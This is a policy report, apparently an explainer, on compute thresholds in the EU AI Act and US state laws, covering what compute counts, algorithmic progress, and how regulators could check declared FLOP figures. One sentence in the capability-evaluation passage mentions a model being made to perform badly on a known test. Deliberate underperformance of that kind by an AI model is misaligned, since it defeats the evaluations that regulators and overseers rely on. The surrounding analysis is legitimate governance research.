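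In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model instead of training a larger one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos cite reductions in training compute of 20 to 76 per cent and suggest an EU threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models, or 2 × 10^24 as a cautious alternative.

**Inference.** They would add a training equivalent when a finished model uses unusually large amounts of compute to answer each request. But that amount can change after release, and customers may control it, so a developer could not calculate the total before deployment. For a similar reason, Erben and colleagues count inference compute only when it forms part of training.

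The lower thresholds would give a regulator more models to follow. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP. They considered that manageable but warned that reuse techniques that need little compute could increase the number significantly.

### The cost of counting more

A wide definition requires information that developers may not have. A company that buys text from a closed model does not know how many operations the seller used. The UltraFeedback project, for example, created training data with 17 models, many of them closed. Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate the compute from the price, but this adds uncertainty. They also acknowledge that detailed reports are a burden and a security risk, because developers would have to share sensitive information.

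Counting some stages of development would barely change the total. Erben and colleagues estimated that the stage in which Tülu 405B, an open model, learned from pairs of better and worse answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including the passes through a reference copy of the model. That is around 0.001 per cent of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used for the original model.

To avoid such work, they would exempt activities from detailed tracking that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. This exemption is too generous near a threshold. If a developer has tracked 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the untracked work makes up just under 20 per cent of the total, the total is about 1.12 × 10^25. DeepSeek-R1's post-training would have been close to the 20 per cent limit. A limit of a few per cent would still exempt the small stage in the Tülu example.

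A wide count can also discourage useful techniques. It assigns a merged model the combined training compute of the two original models, but the merged model is not necessarily twice as capable. A developer near the threshold might therefore avoid merging.

The disagreement is sharper over safety work. Casper and colleagues want to exempt safety work, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no incentive to do less of it, but they would require evidence that it does not also improve capabilities. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training because its effects on safety and capabilities are hard to separate and an exemption would make the count less consistent. The European Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to find a model's weaknesses) if they are purely diagnostic, but it counts training that updates the parameters even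 if the purpose is safety.

Safety training usually adds little to a model's compute total. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research in which fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. At 1 per cent, it would raise a total of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to only 9.6 × 10^24. Exempting safety training would matter more if it came to rely on large amounts of generated data or long reinforcement-learning runs, but a regulator would also find it hardest to rule out a gain in capability in those cases.

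## Can better methods reach the same capability with less compute?

Developers can reach a given capability with less compute each year. Most estimates put the annual reduction between threefold and sixtyfold. A new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP is therefore more capable than one trained with the same compute a year earlier, although the law treats them the same way. Operation counts fail the third test, tracking capability, across models from different years. They track it better among models of the same age, and much of the dispute over thresholds is about whether that is enough.

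### Faster software and better methods

Most of the software choices in the earlier sections change a run's speed or energy use but not its mathematical operation count. Other improvements reduce the arithmetic itself. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If better filtering of the text could produce an equally capable model of the same size from 5 trillion tokens, the accurate count would fall to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

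Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better data as well as better algorithms. They express it as a compute efficiency gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given capability divided by the compute the new method needs. Training compute multiplied by this gain is called effective compute. In the example, the gain is 3, so the shorter run has an effective compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

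Models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ in capability. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, released in 2020. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article by the researcher Anson Ho. From such comparisons, he estimates that training efficiency improves by a factor of two to five each year.

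### How fast is the progress?

The usual historical estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from a 2024 paper, also led by Ho, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training. Most newer estimates are higher.

| Estimate | Annual gain | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper led by Ho | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
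| 2025 benchmark study | 6× | 1–50× | The most capable models, excluding distilled ones |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20× | 2–200× | Matching a capability that another model has already reached |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | All training, including post-training |

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first built a common scale, because the best models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. To do this, they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and estimated each model's capability and each test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 per cent.

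They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k ln(compute) + b.

Here k is the gain from using more compute with the same methods, and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since each generation included several sizes trained in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

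e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result is very sensitive to k. The gain is fourfold using only the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The twentyfold figure in the table is the author's overall expectation for the following year.

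This approach can give absurd results when it uses only a few models. As a warning, Ho cites GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain in compute efficiency were repeated every month, the annual gain would be a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

Some estimates remain near the historical figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a calculation of about threefold based on the prices of open models. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* still gave the range as 3 to 60 times a year.

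The estimates are also less independent than they appear in the table. Ho worked on three of them, and MIRI used Epoch AI's compute figures. Nearly all rely on benchmarks, which developers can train for without improving a model's general abilities to the same extent. A severalfold gain in efficiency each year seems likely, but a regulator could not safely write any one of these rates into law.

### Does the gain depend on the size of the run?

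If efficiency improved tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. A gain that large is hard to explain by changes in model design. Ho attributes much of it to better data, including text generated by stronger models. For example, DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger "teacher" model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Such gains help developers who are catching up more than those in the lead, because the stronger model has to be trained first.

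Part of the measured gain may also come from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The total gain exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

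The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the larger figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, a method that saves a lot of compute near 10^25 FLOP may save much less in a small laboratory's run. Estimates based on the largest models would then overstate how quickly small developers can reproduce them. The savings from better data may not shrink in smaller runs.

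### What a fixed threshold lets through

The next table applies three constant rates of progress to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The middle columns show how much compute today's methods would need to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in the future. The last two columns show how much compute a developer would need in the future to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today.

| Annual gain | Equivalent of 10^25 after 2 years | After 4 years | FLOP to match today's model after 2 years | After 4 years |
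|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 |
| 10× | 10^27 | 10^29 | 10^23 | 10^21 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year, a model trained four years from now with just under 10^25 FLOP, the higher EU threshold, would be as capable as one trained today with about 1,300 times as much compute. Matching a model trained at that threshold today would take less than a tenth of the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

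On the capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With compute held fixed, better methods add about 0.3 points a year. Two years of progress would add 0.59, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Four years would add 1.19, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The yearly rate is highly uncertain, and a range of 0.1 to 0.5 would give a four-year gain of between 0.4 and 2.0.

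The best models improved faster than this, by about 0.55 a year, because developers were also using more compute. New models trained with 10^25 FLOP therefore become more capable over time but fall further behind the best models.

### Reasoning training

Post-training can raise a model's capability sharply while adding little to its training FLOP. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 at its high setting scored 77 per cent and GPT-4o scored 48 per cent. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test, o1 scored 95 per cent and GPT-4o scored 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

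If a developer had pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, another 10 per cent of that compute would bring the total to 9.9 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold. But comparing o1 with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of training, because o1 also uses more compute on each answer and OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o.

GPT-5 was an exception to the usual pattern in which models trained with more compute are more capable. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 was still 0.56 higher on the capability scale, so a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

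The compute advantage of reinforcement learning may shrink as developers scale it up. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimates that the post-training took about 10^26 FLOP and sees no significant improvement in performance from it. Reflection AI may have divided its compute for Beam in a similar way. If a count includes all of this training, large-scale reasoning training can push a model over the threshold just as pre-training can, but the count still misses the early gains that take little compute.

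### Compute spent when a model is used

A training threshold also misses improvements that happen after training. A finished model can perform better by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers from which a program selects the best. This extra computation doesn't count toward the training total.

Ord cites research in which a tenfold increase in inference compute improved performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and lets it generate ten times as many tokens per task. On suitable tasks, it could perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the compute counted under the law would still be 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

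Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a developer might train with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 and make up the difference with more inference compute. At the rates Ord cites, making up for a hundredfold cut in training compute would take between 100 and about 16,000 times as much inference compute. Gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so the substitution may not work at the upper end of that range. Extra inference helps most with tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

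Inference scaling uses extra compute on every task, which limits some risks more than others. If each copy of a model needs 100 times as much compute, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. But someone who wants help with a single dangerous task, such as acquiring a biological weapon, needs only one good answer. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to let more models reach the performance needed for such misuse.

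Tools can add capability with almost no extra training. Claude Code, for example, gives Anthropic's models access to a programmer's files and other software. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that search systems and longer inputs can also give a model current or specialist knowledge after training.

### Poor measure or useful filter?

Hooker concludes from this that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from 39 to 77 per cent. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, although it has only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. These examples are weaker evidence about compute than they appear, because training a small model on far more text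 can take as many operations as training a large one.

Hooker's objection to the choice of number is harder to answer. Scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, mainly predict how well a model will guess the next token. They are much less reliable at predicting when a particular ability will appear, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Hooker found no published justification for either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The lower US threshold for biological models had the same weakness, and one model exceeded it sixfold without appearing to pose a clearly different risk from earlier ones.

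Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. In their account, compute predicts a model's error, the error predicts its capabilities, and the capabilities predict its risk, with some accuracy lost at each step. They defend thresholds as triggers for notification, evaluation and a risk assessment. They argue that costly safeguards should depend on the results, apart from a few precautions that a company could later drop. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which platforms must assess their risks.

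Hooker cites an estimate that enhancements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and uses it to show how much a threshold leaves out. Heim and Koessler cite the same estimate but suggest that regulators could allow for it by setting the threshold about ten times lower. They expected improvements to be gradual and thought a model was unlikely to skip several generations through post-training alone.

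How accurate a compute threshold needs to be as a filter depends on how much harm its mistakes would do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring models to be registered has little downside, and that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using compute to choose which models to evaluate, then using the results to decide which rules apply.

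However, a second-stage evaluation corrects only one kind of error. It can exempt a harmless model that exceeds the threshold from further duties, but a dangerous model below the threshold is never evaluated. Algorithmic progress produces more of these missed models each year, so the two-stage defence is least effective against the strongest part of Hooker's criticism.

Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold more narrowly, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability becomes harder as methods improve. Models developed at the same time can draw on many of the same published methods, so differences in compute among them should say more about differences in capability.

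Compute thresholds will not rank models exactly by capability. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in their data were within about 0.2 of one another on the capability scale, which by their formula corresponds to a 3.3-fold difference in compute. A developer with somewhat better methods could therefore match a rival with about a third of the compute and fall below a threshold set near the leading models. A much lower threshold would catch more such cases, but it would also cover more than 20 models.

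### Moving the threshold

Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on the purpose of the law. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a regulator that wanted to keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^25 FLOP today would have to lower the threshold to 2.8 × 10^23 after two years and 7.7 × 10^21 after four. A regulator that wanted to cover only the largest training runs would have to raise it. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the threshold would be 1.6 × 10^26 after two years and 2.6 × 10^27 after four, which is more than 300,000 times the four-year threshold under the first policy.

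The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which favours raising the compute threshold. Article 51 also requires the European Commission to consider algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency. Heim and Koessler point out that better hardware lets more companies afford a 10^25 FLOP model without making the model more dangerous. This may be a reason to raise the threshold and reduce the burden on those companies.

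Leaving the compute threshold unchanged is also a problem, because it may come to cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Both are several times the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine.

Lowering the threshold to keep covering equally dangerous models as methods improve would eventually stop working. At 40 per cent utilisation, a single H100 could perform 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP in about seven and a half months. Regulators would then have to monitor huge numbers of ordinary computers. *The Closing Window* predicts that compute-based rules will become infeasible if one consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold might not need to fall as fast as methods improve, since society may also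 get better at defending itself.

Revising a threshold would help only if it were done often. Heim and Koessler recommend a review at least every couple of months. The EU still uses its figure from 2023.

A threshold that moves automatically would avoid this delay. Heim and Koessler describe one set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Hooker would select the top 5 to 10 per cent of models each year, ranked by several measures of risk as well as compute. Governments already use moving limits elsewhere. For example, the EU counts people as at risk of poverty if their income is below 60 per cent of the median.

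Both versions need information about other companies' models. A developer planning a run might not know whether the run will be covered, because that could depend on a competitor's secret project. If that competitor trained a model ten times larger, an existing model could fall below the new threshold without becoming any safer. The number of models covered by Hooker's percentage also depends on which models are ranked. Five per cent of 200 models is ten, but if developers released another 800 small models, five per cent would be 50.

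### Revenue and designation

California applies most of its duties only to companies that exceed both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold. Changes to training software do not directly affect revenue, but the revenue threshold cannot extend those duties to models trained with too few operations to reach the compute threshold. The revenue threshold also exempts small developers from most duties, while better methods put more capable models within their reach.

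Regulators could give revenue a larger role by regulating companies as a whole, which Epoch AI suggests as one way to avoid disputes over which compute counts. A large developer would then have duties even if its best model used little training compute, but a small company with a dangerous model would not be covered unless the law included it some other way.

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results, the quality of the training data, and the number of users. The Commission can therefore cover one unusually capable model without also covering hundreds of ordinary ones, as a lower threshold would.

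A model's capabilities are more closely tied to its danger than its training compute is, but they are harder to measure. Small changes in a question can alter a model's score, and tests can miss abilities the model has. A developer could also make a model perform badly on a known test. Most importantly for regulation, nobody can test a model before training it, so the results come too late to decide whether the training run needs protection against theft.

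Effective compute adjusts the operation count for better methods, but the adjustment depends on the benchmark and on the assumed rate of progress. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using methods two years newer than the reference, assuming a threefold improvement per year gives 9 × 10^25, and assuming a tenfold improvement gives 10^27. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now.

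To designate a model by its capabilities, the Commission still has to find it, and a provider whose model is below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission. The scientific panel may notice such a model from public benchmark results after its release, but those results give little warning about a model that no one outside the company has seen.

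## Are the figures accurate and checkable enough to enforce?

FLOP figures are accurate enough to classify most models, because an error of 30 per cent matters only for models near a threshold. For those models the figures are not accurate enough, and the EU guidelines do not make clear what a provider should do when the threshold falls within its margin of error. Regulators also depend on figures that developers supply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand the records behind those figures and impose fines, but it still cannot measure a training run independently.

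### How many models are near a threshold?

With the Commission's 30 per cent margin, an estimate can put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 line only if the true total is between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose there are 20 models for each factor of ten in compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The number in that band is

20 × log₁₀(1.3 / 0.7) ≈ 5.4.

If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, about 12 models fall in the uncertain range, from 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

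Only some of the models in the band would be misclassified. If every estimate were wrong by a factor of 1.3, half of them too high and half too low, about two models would be misclassified. If every provider underestimated by that factor, the number would be the same, but both models would wrongly fall outside the rules. A shared bias, such as a habit of assuming low utilisation, therefore harms enforcement more than random error of the same size.

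The density of 20 is an assumption. The projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* for the end of 2028 implies 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The table also assumes the same density on both sides of 10^25 FLOP.

| Models per factor of ten | Within the 30% margin | Within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 12 |
| 84 | 23 | 51 |

At the same density, about 13 models would fall between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26, where an overestimate could wrongly bring them under the US state laws. Fewer would face the main duties, which also depend on revenue.

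These counts are uncertain. Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models.

Models may be more crowded around the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission published compute estimates for eight models to justify that figure. Three are within the 30 per cent band, and six are within a factor of two of the threshold. The Commission picked these models because they have roughly one billion parameters, so they are not a fair sample, but they show that the threshold falls among ordinary small models.

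### Errors measured in months

Frontier developers keep using more compute, so an underestimate has a similar effect to a delay. If compute grows by a factor g each year and an estimate is too low by a factor e, the delay in months is

12 × ln e / ln g.

| Annual growth in frontier compute | Error of 30% | Error of a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 4× | 2.3 months | 6.0 months |
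| 2.8× | 3.1 months | 8.1 months |

Erben and colleagues put growth at four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to monitor and control AI chips, uses a doubling time of about six months, or about fourfold growth a year. It also gives a total increase of 350 million times over 13 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. The slowest rate in the table follows from Epoch AI's trends in training power and chip efficiency.

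A delay of two or three months is small compared with the age of the EU threshold, which dates from 2023. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, they become 64 times larger in three years. But this comparison applies only to a developer that keeps training larger models. If a company trains a single model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and reports 9.5 × 10^24, that model could stay outside the rules for as long as it is on the market.

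### A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24

Take a provider whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, with an error of up to 30 per cent. The true total is then between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. If every value in that range were equally likely, the chance that the model exceeds the threshold would be

(11.7 − 10) / (11.7 − 6.3) ≈ 31 per cent.

The guidelines give two different tests for when a provider should send a notification. Under the first, it should do so when it can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, and a 31 per cent chance could arguably qualify. Under the second, only the estimated value matters, and a provider below the threshold only has to keep monitoring its total. A provider with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would probably follow the second test and not send a notification.

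The provider must still document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. But the Commission receives those details automatically only with a notification, so it would have to ask for the calculation when an estimate falls just below the threshold.

The 30 per cent margin, which appears in the annex on estimation methods, sets a standard for an acceptable estimate. It does not move the threshold, because the Act's presumption depends on the actual amount of computation. If the true total were 1.1 × 10^25, the model would have crossed the threshold whatever the provider calculated. Article 101 of the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a careful, documented estimate would probably protect the provider from a fine, but it would not exempt the model from the rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

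#### When the estimate changes

According to Erben and colleagues, a developer's forecast improves as a run approaches. Three to twelve months ahead, during hardware planning, the forecast is very uncertain. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks ahead make it more reliable. By the time the company commits its chips, at most two weeks before the start, it has a high-confidence figure. Hardware faults have little effect on the total. During the training of Llama 3, a GPU failed about every three hours, but this reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent.

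Training for longer has a much larger effect. Suppose the provider planned to reach 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days, or 1.5 × 10^23 a day. Seven extra days would take it past 10^25. The two-week period for notifying the Commission would start when the provider knew it would exceed the threshold, which could be the day it approved the extension.

The provider must also keep monitoring the total after release. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training equal to 11 per cent of the original total would bring this model to the threshold.

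#### Contesting the result

Duties begin at different times depending on how a model comes to be classified.

| Route | When the duties begin | How the provider can object |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies the Commission | When the model meets the threshold | By submitting arguments with the notification |
| The provider fails to notify, and the Commission designates the model | When the model met the threshold, with a possible fine | By presenting its case during the proceedings |
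| The Commission designates a model for its capabilities or impact | When the Commission informs the provider | By requesting a reassessment after at least six months |

A provider that underestimates its compute could therefore learn a year after release that it has been in breach all along. If a provider is instead designated because of its model's capabilities, it is not in breach for the period before the designation.

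Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end once it has informed the provider. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be wrong. After a designation based on capabilities, the provider needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" for a reassessment and must wait at least another six months before asking again.

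This procedure deals with capability. A provider that reported 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and later recounted and got 9.5 × 10^24 would instead argue that the presumption never applied. The guidelines' notification rules include no way to withdraw a notice for that reason.

US state laws give less guidance on estimates. The definitions in the California and New York laws don't appear to set a method of estimation or a margin of error, and neither law has a procedure for rebutting the classification. A developer with an estimate of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have to decide for itself whether the law applied, and a dispute about the arithmetic would probably reach a court only after the state had accused the developer of a violation.

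### Checking a declared figure

A developer can report too small a number or keep a whole training run secret. Most available checks work better against one of these than the other.

Erben and colleagues propose comparing the developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. This limit is very generous, since honest estimates usually agree within a factor of two. A company that trained a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could submit one accurate estimate and another of 2 × 10^24 and still be within the limit. A gap of more than twofold would be a better reason to request the full calculation, though not proof of wrongdoing. The comparison also fails if the developer, who supplies the inputs for both estimates, falsifies them consistently.

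#### GPU logs

Logs could record how many chips took part in a run, how long they worked and how fast they processed tokens. A complete set would be unwieldy because some hardware in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails about every 30 minutes, which fills the records of individual chips with interruptions and replacements. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept average participation and utilisation, plus total running time.

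Averages are easier to read but don't show what the chips were doing. For example, the EU total excludes failed experiments and diagnostic tests, which a developer may run on the same cluster. If two programs share a GPU, the usual utilisation reading can't separate them. The developer also keeps the logs, so an inspector would need another source to check that nobody had altered them.

#### Cloud and purchase records

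A cloud company's bills provide that second source for the number of chips and the hours they ran. The bills do not show utilisation, but a very low or very high total of chip-hours can be enough to establish whether training crossed the threshold. The table shows this for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, assuming Nvidia H100s running in a 16-bit format at the 20 to 60 per cent utilisation that Erben and colleagues consider typical.

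| H100-hours used for training | Position relative to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Below 2.8 million | Below, even at 100% utilisation |
| 2.8–4.7 million | Below, unless utilisation was unusually high |
| 4.7–14 million | Depends on utilisation |
| Above 14 million | Above, unless utilisation was unusually low |

A bill for 8.4 million hours is consistent with a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation or 1.2 × 10^25 at 40 per cent. Both percentages are plausible, so a regulator could not tell from the bill that a report of 9 × 10^24 was false. The bill would be enough to disprove a report of 2 × 10^24, which implies utilisation of only 7 per cent. With an 8-bit format, the limits in the table would be half as high.

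Cloud companies already collect this information for billing. According to Ansari, researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from data such as power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their training, and its accuracy falls when a customer splits a training run between several cloud companies.

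The EU would also have trouble obtaining the records. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe and consider the Commission's legal authority over cloud data unclear. They suggest that developers could volunteer the records as proof. But some developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider, so the bill would provide little independent evidence.

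Purchase records can show which companies had enough chips to train a large model, but not whether they trained one. Meta publicly announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. If it used them all for one run at 40 per cent utilisation, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours. For a company of that size, a regulator can infer almost nothing from chip ownership about the compute used to train any particular model.

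#### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that a company falsified a report or hid a training run, even if comparing records might not reveal it. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and the Commission's AI Office has opened a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a provider. The tool is the only one of the Office's three complaint routes that allows anonymity, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

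The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes another route for complaints, for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies can notice missing documentation, but they are unlikely to know how long the developer trained the model. Even insiders would be of little help with an honest error of 20 per cent, because nobody at the developer would know about it.

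#### Looking for large clusters

Regulators could search for undeclared runs by locating the sites that could host them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a government with more resources could find more. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

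Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which can power roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, a site of that size could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, in 29 days. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would need about two megawatts by the same ratio and could reach 10^25 FLOP in less than five months. Satellites could therefore miss a site capable of crossing the EU threshold. They would be more useful for enforcing a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because the same 2,048 chips would take almost four years to reach it.

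Cloud companies could help by checking the identity of large customers. Ansari describes a proposal in which the companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid the warning by renting from several companies, unless the companies shared their totals.

#### Inferring compute from performance

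A model that performs far better than its reported compute would suggest may deserve an investigation. Erben and colleagues recommend looking for such outliers, and a regulator can obtain benchmark scores without the developer's help. But better training methods produce the same pattern as underreporting compute. With efficiency improving severalfold a year, an honest developer with a new method could look more suspicious than a rival that reported half the compute it used.

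#### Meters on the chips

The most direct check would be a counter on each chip that the developer could not alter. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters for floating-point operations, but they are meant for debugging and software can access them. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

Even a perfect meter would count the wrong quantity for the EU threshold, because it would include recomputation. The developer would still have to explain which operations to subtract. The meter would also miss the operations the developer used to generate data on someone else's chips.

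### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Ansari's April 2026 review found that the EU, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical method for checking those figures or for finding undisclosed runs.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can request information, evaluate models and have a model recalled from the market. It can also fine a company solely for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

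The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum is three quarters of its annual turnover, so a small developer near the compute threshold has a strong reason to keep good records. Following the Code of Practice can reduce a fine.

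The AI Office soon used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler writes that the Office expects providers to have checked whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers whose models present systemic risk received additional questions.

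An implementing regulation sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine. It entered into force on 10 August and covers the technical access providers must give and the selection of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that a draft would have let the Commission require access to source code, model weights (the trained parameters) and hosting infrastructure.

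To check an architecture-based estimate, an inspector with access to the weights could count the parameters and work out from the design how many are active for each token, but could not determine from the weights how many tokens the developer used. With 100 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens give 9 × 10^24 FLOP and 18 trillion give 1.08 × 10^25. The inspector would need the training logs to tell these apart.

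Ansari's finding therefore still holds for the EU, although a false report now carries more risk. Like a tax authority, the Commission relies on declarations that it can audit, and it can penalise false ones. That can be effective against a company with offices, customers and revenue in Europe, but it does little to help the Commission find a training run it has no reason to suspect.

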